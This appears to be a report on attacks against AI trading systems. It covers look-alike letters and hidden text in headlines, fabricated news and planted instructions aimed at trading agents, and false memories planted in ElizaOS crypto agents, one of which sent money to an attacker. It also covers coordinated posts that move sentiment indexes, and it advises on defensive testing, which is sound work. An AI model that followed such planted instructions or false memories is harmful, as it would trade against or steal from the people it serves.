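Hidden text usually relies on formatting code that stops a browser from displaying it. A program that extracts the text but ignores this code will still pass the hidden passage to the model. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) documents the same problem in Office files, where two common extraction tools passed on a hidden false security certification as ordinary report content. The model then has no basis for distinguishing it from the visible text. Extraction can also leave out visible text. Tools that read only the main body of a document omit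 footers and footnotes that a person would see, so a warning in a company report can be lost without any attacker involved.

### Nine Nvidia headlines

Rizvani and colleagues tried both techniques on the nine Nvidia headlines from 1 August 2024. With look-alike letters in the company's name, the mapping step matched none of the headlines to Nvidia, down from eight. The sentiment scores hardly changed, but the system discards headlines it cannot map, so their scores had no effect.

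For the other test, the researchers added the same short hidden phrase about losses and layoffs to every headline. All seven positive scores turned negative, and the two negative ones fell from -0.290 to -0.961. Across all nine headlines:

- daily mean before = 4.495 ÷ 9 = 0.499
- daily mean after = -8.038 ÷ 9 = -0.893
- change in the seven-day mean = (-0.893 − 0.499) ÷ 7 = -0.199

With the invented inputs from the earlier trading example, the combined signal falls from 0.0193 to -0.0006. This drop cancels the purchase, as losing every headline did, but does not trigger a short sale, which requires a signal of -0.015.

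As with rewording, altering one headline would not be enough to cancel the purchase, but altering the two with the largest swings would.

### One stock, one day, about 8,000 trials

In the full experiment, released in January 2026, Rizvani and colleagues measured how much one day of altered headlines costs over 14 months. For each of the ten stocks and each day with news about it, they altered that day's headlines about the stock and reran the backtest with the same prices, trading costs and rules. Ten stocks, about 420 days and two techniques give roughly 8,000 trials.

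| With FinBERT | Look-alike letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on headlines | 99.1% not mapped correctly | 65.6% changed sign |
| Mean change in cumulative return | -3.67 points | -3.18 points |
| Mean change, Nvidia trials only | about -1.7 points | about -3.2 points |
| Worst trial (Tesla, 28 February 2024) | -17.7 points | -17.7 points |

The 65.6% figure probably understates how well hidden text works, because a headline that is already negative cannot turn negative. The 99.1% figure (5,957 of 6,012 headlines) is weak evidence about FinBERT itself, because FinBERT only labels sentiment and another model presumably did the mapping in that system.

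The experiment measured cumulative returns over 14 months, but the paper's abstract describes the losses as reductions in annual returns, and Ren and colleagues repeat that description in their survey. Each trial altered every headline about the chosen stock, so the paper's claim that changing "just one headline" can cause a substantial loss holds only for days with a single headline.

### Would a harmless change cost as much?

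Each pair of backtests differed only in the altered headlines, so the alterations caused the whole difference in results. This does not show that the hostile content mattered, because a harmless alteration could also have changed an order. One different order leaves the system with different cash and holdings, which can change the size of later orders or leave no money for them. Rizvani and colleagues themselves describe a cascade that affects all future trading decisions.

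The size of the losses suggests that this cascade accounts for most of them. Trading returned 19.2% with news and 7.9% without it, so all the news together added about 11.3 percentage points. If 4,200 stock-days (one stock on one day) contributed equally, losing one would lower the return by about 0.003 points. But the average trial with look-alike letters, which in effect deletes one stock-day of news, lowered it by 3.67 points, more than a thousand times as much. The 11.3 points is a rough estimate because the two systems' settings were tuned separately, but no reasonable correction would close that gap.

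Other details also suggest a backtest that is sensitive to any disturbance:

- Every trial with look-alike letters changed at least one order, although losing one day's news should often leave a seven-day mean on the same side of the threshold.
- The worst result came from altering Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, and the best, a gain of 4.58 points, from altering Nvidia headlines the next day. Both dates fall in the first month, with almost all of the trading still to come.
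- Both techniques had the same worst stock, day and loss, so the loss probably depended on which order changed, whatever the text said.

The figure of -17.7 points is also the lowest of thousands of results, so it would be very low if the results varied widely for any reason.

The paper lacks an obvious control, which is to make random, harmless changes to the headlines and measure how much the returns vary. The "Controls" paragraph in its appendix covers only prompts, ticker lists and limits on output length.

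Research on other strategies shows that harmless choices can matter this much, though they often matter less. Newfound Research's *quantifying timing luck* (2018) found that changing only the day of the month a strategy traded moved its annual return from 9.6% to 11.1% over 55 years. The firm estimated that this choice makes a single year's return vary by 3.14 points, close to the average loss in the headline experiment. However, Newfound moved every trading date, while the headline attack altered only one day.

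In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), Yin, Miki and colleagues ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs. The programs' results differed by less than 0.75 points for 12 strategies, but by up to 3.71 points for strategies that traded heavily at high cost. In *QuantCortex* (2026), final wealth differed by up to 3.89% of the starting capital between two ways of accounting for identical portfolio decisions.

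Results can vary even more when a language model chooses the trades. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that one model's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, can range from -1 to +2 across runs on identical market data. In *EvolveTrade* (2026), however, monthly returns had standard deviations of about one percentage point or less across repeated runs of simple agents using GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these studies changed one random order in a system like Rizvani and colleagues', so a harmless spread of several points is plausible there but unproven.

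The changes skewed toward losses, which counts against pure chance. With look-alike letters, the average change was -3.67 points and the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 4.46. Losses therefore contributed about 4.07 points to the average size, and gains only 0.40. Hidden text lowered the return in 77.3% of trials. Harmless changes that scattered evenly around the original result would lower it about half the time.

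Even so, luck could explain this asymmetry. If the unaltered run made unusually lucky trades, almost any disturbance would lower its return on average. The 8,000 trials also share the same prices and most of the same trades, so they provide far less evidence than 8,000 independent tests would. The experiment gives good evidence that altered headlines mislead the models, but only weak evidence of how much one altered day reduces returns.

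### Which models were fooled

The researchers repeated the experiment with other models, using versions available in July and August 2025. The table shows eight of the ten.

| Model | Return without attack | Correct mapping, before and after look-alike letters | Sign changed by hidden text | Average size of change in return, look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 90.9% → 11.2% | 85.0% | 3.9 points |
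| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90.0% → 0.9% | 65.6% | 4.5 points |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 93.2% → 12.8% | 84.0% | 4.0 points |
| o3 | 16.8% | 96.7% → 88.4% | 40.0% | 0.5 points |
| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 95.0% → 46.4% | 86.4% | 2.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 94.9% → 36.0% | 45.0% | 2.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 94.5% → 50.0% | 43.0% | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 91.3% → 12.1% | 86.0% | 3.8 points |

The three finance-specific models earned the most and were among the easiest to fool. But Gemini 1.5 Pro earned the least and was about as easy to fool, so higher earnings did not always go with greater vulnerability. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was the most robust, and the researchers say it recognised the Cyrillic letters and corrected them.

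On these figures, switching from FinLLaMA to o3 gives up 2.7 points of return and avoids about 3.4 points of damage from an attack. The switch would be worthwhile only if the operator thought an attack in that period was at least about 80% likely. An operator could instead use o3 for ticker mapping and keep a finance-specific model for sentiment, since look-alike letters mainly harm the mapping. The researchers did not test that combination, and it would leave the sentiment model exposed to hidden text.

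Some of the sign reversals are hard to reconcile with the changes in average score. GPT-5's score changed sign on 43% of headlines, but its average fell by only 0.10. If all those scores had gone from +1 to -1, the average would have fallen by 0.86. GPT-4o-mini's score changed sign on 46% of headlines, and its average rose slightly. Either many scores became positive after the researchers added bad news, or the two measures are not comparable.

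The paper also reports the share of days on which look-alike letters affected each trading system. For nine of the ten models, that share and the drop in mapping accuracy are equal to one decimal place. These are different quantities, so the match suggests that the researchers reused the accuracy figures instead of counting affected days.

Another complication in the hidden-text test is that the printed sentiment prompt mentions that the text may contain HTML, the code of web pages, although the paper states that its prompts do not mention HTML. This could have made the general models more likely to treat the hidden phrase as part of the headline.

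Later models still make mistakes on text with look-alike characters (homoglyphs). *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested content moderation on Chinese text with characters swapped for look-alikes from other scripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94% to 97% of its correct answers, depending on the test condition, while GPT-5.5 kept 76% to 85%. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular chat models recognise and restore many homoglyphs but miss others. A test that uses only one set of look-alike letters can therefore overstate a model's safety.

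More capable models can be more vulnerable to invisible characters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested models with instructions encoded in these characters. Claude Sonnet followed the instructions in 47.4% of tests and GPT-5.2 in 10.3%, compared with 0.9% for the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini. Models with access to tools did so more often because they could decode characters they would otherwise have ignored. A firm that upgrades its model to resist homoglyphs should rerun its invisible-character tests on the new model.

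### Could an attacker control a vendor's headlines?

The researchers altered headlines just before feeding them to the model and assumed that no earlier step would have cleaned the altered text. They did not send an altered headline through Refinitiv and do not know whether Refinitiv cleans its text.

Look-alike letters are more likely than hidden text to get through, because a feed that carries foreign names has to accept foreign letters. Hidden text works only if every step between the writer and the model preserves the formatting code. If a vendor's screen shows headlines as plain text, traders would see both the code and the words it was meant to hide. Hidden text is therefore mainly a risk for systems that scrape web pages. Rizvani and colleagues found that three of four common scraping libraries keep it.

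An attacker would also have trouble altering all the headlines about a stock. On a day with nine Nvidia headlines, a dishonest editor can probably alter only those from one publication. Someone who controls the connection to a customer could alter all nine, but only for that customer. Altering all nine for every customer requires access at the vendor, where staff are likely to notice if a major company's headlines stop matching its ticker.

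An altered headline also leaves evidence in any archive that stores the original character codes. Rizvani and colleagues suggest that an accused publisher could claim an honest mistake. That might be plausible for one Cyrillic letter from an editor who switches keyboards, but hardly for an invisible phrase about layoffs. An insider at a professional vendor would take a considerable risk for an uncertain effect, since more than a fifth of the hidden-text trials did not lower the target's return. The risk of an attack is higher on a company's own website or an obscure news site, where the attacker may write the page's code.

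### How to run the test

Testers should first check whether altered text reaches the model intact. In a private copy of the pipeline, they can send altered headlines through each type of feed and compare the character codes sent with those the model receives. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a similar check for text messages, in which homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. If a news feed removes these characters, the model's weakness to them matters less for that feed.

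For web pages, testers should compare the text a browser displays with the text the pipeline extracts. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) checks each piece of text for visibility, font size, position, clipping and contrast with the background, and also reads comments and image descriptions. Testers should fetch each page both as a browser and as the trading system, because a site can serve different text to AI programs.

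A difference between the two versions does not prove an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found hidden text in 3.4% of 142.7 million issues, code proposals and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. To interpret a difference, testers need to know how often hidden text occurs in their own sources.

The next step is to run the backtest with the attack and with controls on the same stocks and days:

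| Change | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Look-alike letters in the company's name | The effect of lost news |
| Negative hidden text | The effect of a reversed score |
| Neutral hidden text of the same length | Whether the model reacts to the code or to the meaning |
| One order cancelled or reversed at random | How far any stray order moves the final return |

Testers should report the average change in return with the attack minus the average change with a random order. If the two averages are about equal, the system is fragile, but the attack is no worse than an ordinary error. Testers should compare a worst case such as -17.7 points with the worst result from an equal number of random changes.

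Testers should also repeat each run if a language model is involved. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), a study of attacks on teams of trading agents, repeated its GPT-4.1 tests three times and found a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points in attack success rates. It treats differences of a few points as suggestive, not conclusive. Finally, testers should start the backtest on several dates, so that a change in the first month does not always have more than a year of later trades to affect.

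## Testing trading agents with fabricated news and planted instructions

Look-alike letters and hidden text work only if a news feed passes them on unchanged, but any channel that carries true reports can also carry a false one written in ordinary words.

An agent that ignores a planted instruction may still act on a false report. Developers train models to follow the operator's prompt over a post that tells the agent to drop its trading rules. A false report doesn't conflict with that prompt, because the agent's job is to trade on news. The main evidence on this difference is an experiment that Wang and Saxena released in October 2026.

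### Nine techniques on 15 stocks

The researchers attacked their own small GPT-4o-mini agent. Its prompt includes a trend rule to lean towards buying when the price is above its 20-day and 50-day averages and towards selling when it is below both. The agent also receives other technical indicators, its current position and cash, and a block of news. In each trial, the researchers added one attack text to the news and compared the agent's action and number of shares with its decision on the same data without the attack. They counted the attack as a success if either differed.

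The researchers wrote five texts for each of nine techniques and ran every text ten times on each of 15 US stocks, for 6,750 runs. Follow-up tests brought the total to about 10,000.

| Technique | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| **Fabricated news, all five techniques** | **61.7%** |
| One concrete false event | 79.1% |
| Invented panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion credited to several sources | 61.6% |
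| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claim that the market's mood has turned | 50.7% |
| **Planted instructions, all four techniques** | **13.8%** |
| Claiming authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| Replacing its instructions | 16.9% |
| Bypassing its trading limits | 8.9% |
| Misusing its tools | 6.7% |

Two rows do not quite fit their categories. The tool-misuse row counts as a planted instruction, but the agent has no tools to misuse. Without that row, the average for planted instructions rises to 16.2%. The one-sided selection counts as fabricated news, but it includes an instruction to decide on the listed evidence alone. Without it, the average for fabricated news rises to about 64%, so neither row changes the overall result.

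Fabricated news also succeeded more often than planted instructions on all 15 stocks, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The exact percentages are less certain, because all 6,750 runs used market data from a single trading day, and repeating each test ten times at a low temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary) adds little information. On three stocks the rate for fabricated news was exactly 40.0%, as it would be if ten of the 25 texts always worked and the other 15 never did. In effect, the experiment tested 25 false texts and 20 instructions in 15 market situations.

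The researchers also ran the agent 150 times without an attack to check for random changes, and its decision never changed. They did not test harmless text of a similar length in the main test, so they acknowledge that the rates may partly reflect the effect of adding any text at all.

### The agent's plans and the type of event

Without an attack, the agent planned to buy five of the stocks and hold the other ten. A concrete false event changed every planned purchase and 69% of the planned holds. An invented indicator panel changed only 12% of the purchases but 91% of the holds.

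Wang and Saxena explain the 12% by arguing that a false panel cannot contradict a purchase that the real indicators already justify. A simpler explanation is that the panel favours the stock, so it agrees with a planned purchase, and a trial in which nothing changes counts as a failure. The agent may have been just as likely to rely on the false panel in those trials. Similarly, the attacks scored 0% when the agent already owned the stock, because it was going to sell anyway. Wang and Saxena caution against treating that 0% as robustness.

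The stock mattered more than the technique, with success rates for fabricated news ranging from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Part of this range reflects the agent's plans, since the average was 68% for stocks it planned to hold and 48% for those it planned to buy. But it planned to hold both Microsoft and Amazon, so its plans don't explain the whole range. One day of data is not enough to separate the effect of the company from the effect of its chart that day. The success of planted instructions varied as much, from never on Apple to more than half the time on Amazon, so the 14% average understates the risk for someone who trades Amazon.

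A second test, on the next trading day, used 22 false events of seven types and succeeded in 55% of 990 runs.

| Type of event | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Regulation and legal action | 67% |
| Management, insiders and short sellers | 64% |
| Takeovers, buybacks and other corporate actions | 58% |
| Options and market structure | 54% |
| The wider economy | 49% |
| Earnings, forecasts and analysts | 46% |
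| General narrative about the stock | 26% |

Success rates varied widely within these averages. Within regulation and legal action, a rumour about export controls succeeded in 87% of runs, but a report of an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, succeeded in only 29%. Good news succeeded more often than bad news in every matched pair. For example, reports of earnings above expectations succeeded in 71% of runs, compared with 22% for earnings below them. The likely reason is again the agent's position. An agent with no shares can buy on good news, but bad news often gives it no reason to change its plan.

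The attack's success rate also varied with the trading mode the operator chose. Across five stocks, it averaged 70% in aggressive mode, 55% in medium and 28% in conservative. In conservative mode, the rate was 0% on the three stocks the agent planned to hold and 70% on the two it planned to buy. For one of those two, Tesla, the attack succeeded more often in conservative mode than in aggressive mode, where the rate was 50%. A cautious prompt seems to make the agent less likely to open a new trade on a false report, but it does not stop a false report from cancelling a trade the agent already planned.

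### A named source and a sense of urgency

Two of the false events, an arrest and an admission of inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. The researchers then changed one feature of the arrest report at a time. Removing either the named source or the words that marked it as breaking news lowered its success rate from 100% to 0%. Adding a phrase that called the report unconfirmed cut its success rate by 60% to 80%. Changing its length made little difference.

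This is the experiment's most striking finding, but the evidence for it is narrow. Each of the five claims in the wording test was tested on a single stock with five repetitions, and only the arrest claim dropped to 0%. One of the "source" details that Wang and Saxena removed was a trading halt, a separate fact that a reader could check with the exchange, so removing it weakens the report's content as well as its apparent credibility. They also cite a study of forecasting models in which the claimed publisher made no difference.

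Real breaking news also cites sources and sounds urgent, so a filter that removes text with these features would hide true reports from the agent as well. A tester who tries only bare claims, with no source or urgency, could conclude that an agent is safe when it isn't.

A report that named a different company changed the agent's decision only 7% of the time, mostly among related technology companies. Adding up to 240 other headlines did not stop the attack, which succeeded in all 12 set-ups, on three stocks. However, those headlines were general market news recycled from a pool of 12, and none contradicted the false report. In practice, a company might deny an arrest within minutes, and the experiment does not show how the agent would respond to both the report and the denial.

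### Results by model

In the main experiment, the researchers placed each attack text at the end of the news, under a marker that labelled it as adversarial. In a later test, they put the same kind of text at the top of the feed as an ordinary headline with no label. The table combines this later test with a separate comparison of OpenAI models, which used other texts and stocks, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

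| Test | Model | Labelled | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five texts, five stocks | GPT-4o-mini | 65% | Not tested |
| | GPT-4o | 44% | Not tested |
| | GPT-5 | 45% | Not tested |
| Twelve texts, three stocks | GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, never changed its decision when the item was labeled as an attack. That was the right response, but real attackers do not label their posts, so operators should use the 46% figure. The blended version changed both the item's position and its label, so the test does not separate their effects.

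For GPT-4o-mini, the same change added 26 percentage points. The 62% in the main experiment, where every item carried the label, may therefore be too low for an unlabelled post. But the researchers picked the 12 texts because they had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so the blended results do not represent false news in general.

The attacks had almost the same average success rate against GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the two models have different weaknesses. GPT-4o did not act on invented indicators or agreement among invented sources, both of which clashed with the real data in its prompt, but concrete false events succeeded 93% of the time. Against GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, concrete false events succeeded 43% of the time and invented indicators 60%. The false events never worked for the two stocks GPT-5 would otherwise have held, but they succeeded between 33% and 100% of the time for the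 other three.

Some of GPT-5's 45% may be ordinary variation, because the 150 attack-free runs that ruled out random changes used GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 does not let users lower its temperature, so the researchers took the majority of three runs as its normal decision.

They focused on cheap models on the grounds that a retail agent has to be fast and cost almost nothing per decision. That reasoning quickly became outdated, as Robinhood's September demonstration already used much newer models.

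### Newer models and famous hoaxes

The same researchers, Wang and Saxena, tested newer models in their September 2026 review of trading agents. In each test, they gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash a position of 300 shares and one of five false news items, then asked it for one order. One item reported an invented SEC investigation and cited no source. The other four were hoaxes that had moved real markets, some slightly altered. The table shows how often each model sold.

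| False item | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the agents sold, they nearly always sold their whole position. The invented investigation worked far better here than a similar story did against GPT-4o-mini (29%). The models differ, and these agents had shares to sell, while the earlier agent usually had none.

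Naming a source did not seem to make false reports more convincing to Luna. It almost always held its shares after the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, usually replying that the news needed confirmation, but sold in 77% of cases after a report of an investigation that named no source. Perhaps it is more cautious about national emergencies than about company news, or it recognised the two hoaxes.

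Gemini clearly recognised the 2013 hoax tweet when it included Barack Obama's name. The researchers had replaced his name with "the President". When they restored it, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Tests that use famous hoaxes may therefore measure a model's memory, which won't help it detect a new false report.

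The operator's prompt affected these models too. When the researchers divided the decisions among prompts for five types of investor, including a long-term saver, a value investor and a day trader, the share of decisions to sell after the invented investigation fell from 100% to 67% for DeepSeek and from 77% to 53% for Luna. The saver and the value investor tended to hold.

These are the newest models in Wang and Saxena's two papers. Luna's result suggests that some recent models respond cautiously to dramatic reports, but the Emulex result shows that they don't do so reliably. Operators who use a later model need to test it.

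### When planted instructions work just as well

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, another 2026 study, found no advantage for fabricated news over planted instructions. It tested a team of agents running on GPT-4.1 models, using data on Bitcoin and four large technology stocks from the first quarter of 2026. The attacker controlled a tenth of the items that one analyst agent received. Fabricated news succeeded on 22% of days when the aim was to make the agents sell and 19% when it was to make them buy. Instructions added to genuine social media posts succeeded on 30% and 24% respectively, but statistical tests showed no clear difference between the two attacks.

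This study used a stricter measure, which may partly explain the lower rate for fabricated news. An attack succeeded only if the final decision became the one the attacker wanted, and days when the agents had already chosen that action did not count. In Wang and Saxena's event test, 474 of the 543 changed decisions went in the intended direction, and counting only those lowers the success rate from 55% to 48%. By this rough comparison, most of the gap must have other causes.

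One likely cause is the team itself, since some arrangements of several agents also cut attack success sharply in Wang and Saxena's tests. Another likely cause is that many of Wang and Saxena's instructions are of the old "ignore previous instructions" type, which developers have trained models to resist for years. Their 14% is probably a low estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve.

Planted instructions that work can also do more damage than fabricated news. An agent with no tools can only make a bad trade, but Wang and Saxena reviewed the public code of seven trading-agent designs and found two that run model-written code on the operator's own computer without isolating it. A single successful instruction there could expose passwords or files. Fabricated news looks like the larger risk for an agent without tools, but an agent that can run code or move money needs equally thorough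 tests for planted instructions.

### Attacks from inside the system

Some studies that appear to measure the effect of false news also give the attacker access that an outsider would not have. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that edits genuine news instead of inventing events, for example by reversing a trend, changing a figure or substituting a different cause. It discards versions that stray too far from the original or that a detector flags as false. After each round, it favours the kinds of edit that have already changed the agent's decisions.

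They tested it on an agent with a long-term memory, trading Bitcoin over 60 days in March and April 2023. On average, 69% of the items the agent retrieved were false, and its decision changed on 16 of the 60 days (26.67%). But the program had also altered the agent's prompt to induce a bias such as overconfidence or fear of losses, which an attacker who can only post news could not do. Without that step, the agent's decision still changed on 14 days (23.33%), so the edited news accounts for most of the effect.

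The 69% exposure is a bigger obstacle to applying the result elsewhere, because few attackers could supply two-thirds of what an agent reads about Bitcoin. Exposure alone did not guarantee success, since a rival method reached 73% but changed the decision on only nine days. The agent's return fell slightly under the main attack, from 23.50% to 22.27%, and rose under all three rival attacks. The test covered only one asset and 60 linked decisions, so these differences are weak evidence of any effect on profit.

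In *TradeTrap* (December 2025), Yan, Mei and colleagues altered agents' prompts, their records of past trades and the data their tools returned, then replayed one month of trading in about 100 Nasdaq stocks. They tested an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools, and a procedural agent, which follows fixed steps. In the worst case, false information about its holdings led the procedural agent to keep selling short, and it lost 61%. The same kind of tampering raised the adaptive agent's return from 7.8% to 9.8%. These results show why an operator should protect an agent's records, but they do not measure what an outsider can do by publishing a post.

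One of their tests did use only fabricated news. The adaptive agent returned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with false news. The procedural agent returned 5.8% with false news, which Yan and colleagues describe as close to its normal result. But elsewhere in the paper, procedural agents return only about 1% without an attack. Against that baseline, the false news increased the agent's return, so one month's return is weak evidence of an attack's effect.

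### False memories in crypto agents

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker can plant false memories in ElizaOS, a popular framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They first showed that a simple request in a reply on X could make their test agent send real cryptocurrency to a stranger. A warning in the prompt to treat such replies as data stopped that attack.

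The warning did not stop attacks that used false memories. A model may reject an instruction in a stranger's message but follow the same instruction when it appears in its own history. ElizaOS keeps one history across users and platforms and reads it before acting. The researchers placed a false record in that history through a chat on Discord. The agent's visible reply answered only a harmless question, so nothing looked wrong. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address.

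Patlan and colleagues then compared the two attacks on 135 multi-step tasks, such as transfers and trades, using four models. Against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the most capable of the four, ordinary planted instructions almost never worked, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. The comparison assumes the attacker has already inserted the false record into the agent's memory, which may be the hardest part. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the 55.1% rate is weak evidence about current ones.

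The design weakness may remain after the figure no longer holds. In their review of public code, Wang and Saxena found four trading-agent designs that save memories and reuse them without checking their contents. False reports can enter these memories as easily as planted instructions can.

Patlan and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, extra training on examples that included false memories, and the attacks' success rate on simple one-step tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. Warnings in the prompt stopped only about 30% of attacks. The training examples were of the same general kind as the attacks in the test, so a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

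### Setting up a test

Testers should use a private copy of the agent that cannot place real orders or publish anything. For each stock and day, they should first run the agent several times without an attack to record what it decides and how often its decision varies between runs. These runs should include decisions to buy, sell and hold, both with and without shares in the account. Testers can then add one attack text at a time, in the same form and position in which the real feed would deliver it.

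| Added text | Response to look for |
|---|---|
| Harmless news of similar length | No change |
| False report with a source and urgency | No trade until another source confirms it |
| The same report without those features | No trade |
| False report followed by a genuine-looking denial | A return to the original plan |
| True report of a similar event | A sensible trade once confirmed |
| Planted instruction | No change, and no unusual use of tools |

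The true reports are essential because an agent that ignores all sudden news would pass every other row but be useless for trading on news. The reports should date from after the model's training data ends.

Testers should report separately how often the agent's decision changed at all, how often it changed in the direction of the false report, and how often the agent missed true news. They should exclude from the second figure any trial in which the agent already planned to do what the false report suggested, and state how many they excluded. For an agent with a memory, they should also inspect what it stored, remove the attack text from the feed and run the agent for several more days, because an attack still succeeds if it changes a decision days later.

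## Measuring how far coordinated posts can move a sentiment index

A single false report can determine a trading agent's order, but a sentiment index averages many posts. A manipulator who can only post must therefore publish many posts to move the index, and the number needed depends on the index's formula.

### What 20 posts do

Suppose 100 genuine posts about a stock average +0.2 on one day, and someone adds 20 posts that each score -1:

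- daily mean before = 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2
- daily mean after = (20 − 20) ÷ 120 = 0
- change in the seven-day average = -0.2 ÷ 7 = -0.029

Lowering the mean score of N genuine posts from m to a target t takes N × (m − t) ÷ (t − a) added posts with score a. This number is proportional to N, so one hostile post can be enough for a stock with five genuine posts a day. An even smaller shift may change an index that ranks stocks. VanEck's fund, for example, changes its holdings when two stocks swap places at the cut-off for its top 75, and the gap between them can be tiny.

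The effect on the seven-day average also depends on how the publisher calculates it. If it is the mean of seven daily means, unlimited posting on one day can lower it by at most 1.2 ÷ 7 = 0.17. If the publisher pools the week's posts, 140 hostile posts on one day cancel out 700 genuine ones and bring the average to zero. Pooling gives busy days more weight, which can be useful, but it also lets an attacker move the weekly average further in a single day.

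Averaging over a week weakens the attack but also makes it harder to notice. If genuine scores are spread evenly from -0.6 to +1, chance typically moves a daily mean of 100 posts by about 0.05 and a seven-day average by about 0.02. The 20 hostile posts therefore stand out in the daily figure but are hard to detect in the weekly one. Real posts influence each other, so real indexes vary more than this. A publisher should still monitor the daily values, even if customers see only the weekly average.

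### Medians and trimmed means

A median takes the middle score, and a trimmed mean discards a fixed share of posts at each end before averaging. How well either resists coordinated posts depends on how much genuine posters disagree. The table uses two invented sets of 100 posts, both with a mean and median of 0.2. In the spread-out set, scores run evenly from -0.6 to +1. In the close set, 80 scores run evenly from 0.1 to 0.3, ten are -0.6 and ten are +1.

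| Daily value after 20 posts at -1 | Spread-out set | Close set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% off each end | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Trimming 10% from each end barely helps because hostile posts make up 17% of the total. Eight of them survive, while the trim at the other end removes 12 genuine favourable posts. The median works much better when most people agree. Bringing it to zero or below takes 80 hostile posts in the close set but only 25 in the spread-out set, barely more than the plain mean requires. None of these averages therefore gives much protection to stocks that people disagree about.

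The median resists true posts as much as false ones. If 20 investors are the first to notice a fraud and post about it, the median in the close set falls only to 0.17. The median also doesn't reflect how extreme a post is, so 20 mild posts that score 0 lower it as much as 20 furious ones. An attacker can therefore write reasonable-sounding posts, which are harder to spot, without weakening the effect.

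### Accounts, followers and likes

An index can also average each account's posts first and then weight every account equally. If the 100 genuine posts come from 100 accounts and one account writes all 20 hostile posts, the index falls only to (20 − 1) ÷ 101 = 0.19. The attacker would need 20 accounts to bring it down to 0.

Accounts are cheap to buy. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested the market for fake engagement for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. In 2025, an account on X cost an average of 1.3 euro cents, so 20 would cost about 26 cents. An account on the Russian network VKontakte cost 71.5 cents, about 55 times as much. The protection from counting one vote per account therefore depends on the platform's registration checks, although a publisher can raise the price of manipulation by ignoring new accounts.

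Weighting by popularity changes what the attacker has to buy. The table assumes 500 followers per genuine account and 50 likes per genuine post.

| Rule | What brings the day's index to zero | Genuine signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per account | 20 hostile accounts | A well-informed regular counts no more than a passer-by |
| Weight by followers | One hostile account with 10,000 followers | Early warnings from small accounts |
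| Weight by likes | 1,000 extra likes on one genuine post that scores -1 | Opinions that few people have seen yet |

In the last case, the attacker writes nothing, so every post in the index is sincere and checking the text or its author reveals no problem. Weighting by the logarithm of likes would limit the fall to about 0.19, but a real surge of agreement would then have little effect too. Weighting by views would be a poor choice because €10 bought 156,000 views on X.

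Platforms remove fake accounts and engagement, but often too late for a daily index. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that X had removed 82% of the fake accounts after five weeks, and that 43% of the fake engagement was still online after four weeks. Across platforms, about three-quarters of the engagement they ordered arrived within 72 hours, so a seven-day index would probably have counted much of it before any removal. A publisher can recalculate old values once a platform suspends accounts, but its customers will already have traded on the originals.

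A publisher can use its archive to measure how exposed its index is to coordinated posts. For each asset and day, it adds hostile posts to a private copy of the data until the index crosses a level that matters to customers, then records how many posts, accounts or likes that took. The days with the lowest numbers matter most. The publisher should run the copy through its usual steps for removing duplicates and selecting posts, because these steps can affect the result more than the choice of average does.

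### Bots that post about stocks

In the best-documented campaign, tweets mentioned obscure stocks alongside famous ones. For *Cashtag piggybacking* (2018), Cresci, Lillo and colleagues collected about nine million tweets from May to September 2017 that contained a cashtag (a dollar sign followed by a ticker). They found 1,926 peaks, or hours in which the number of tweets about a stock exceeded its average by ten standard deviations.

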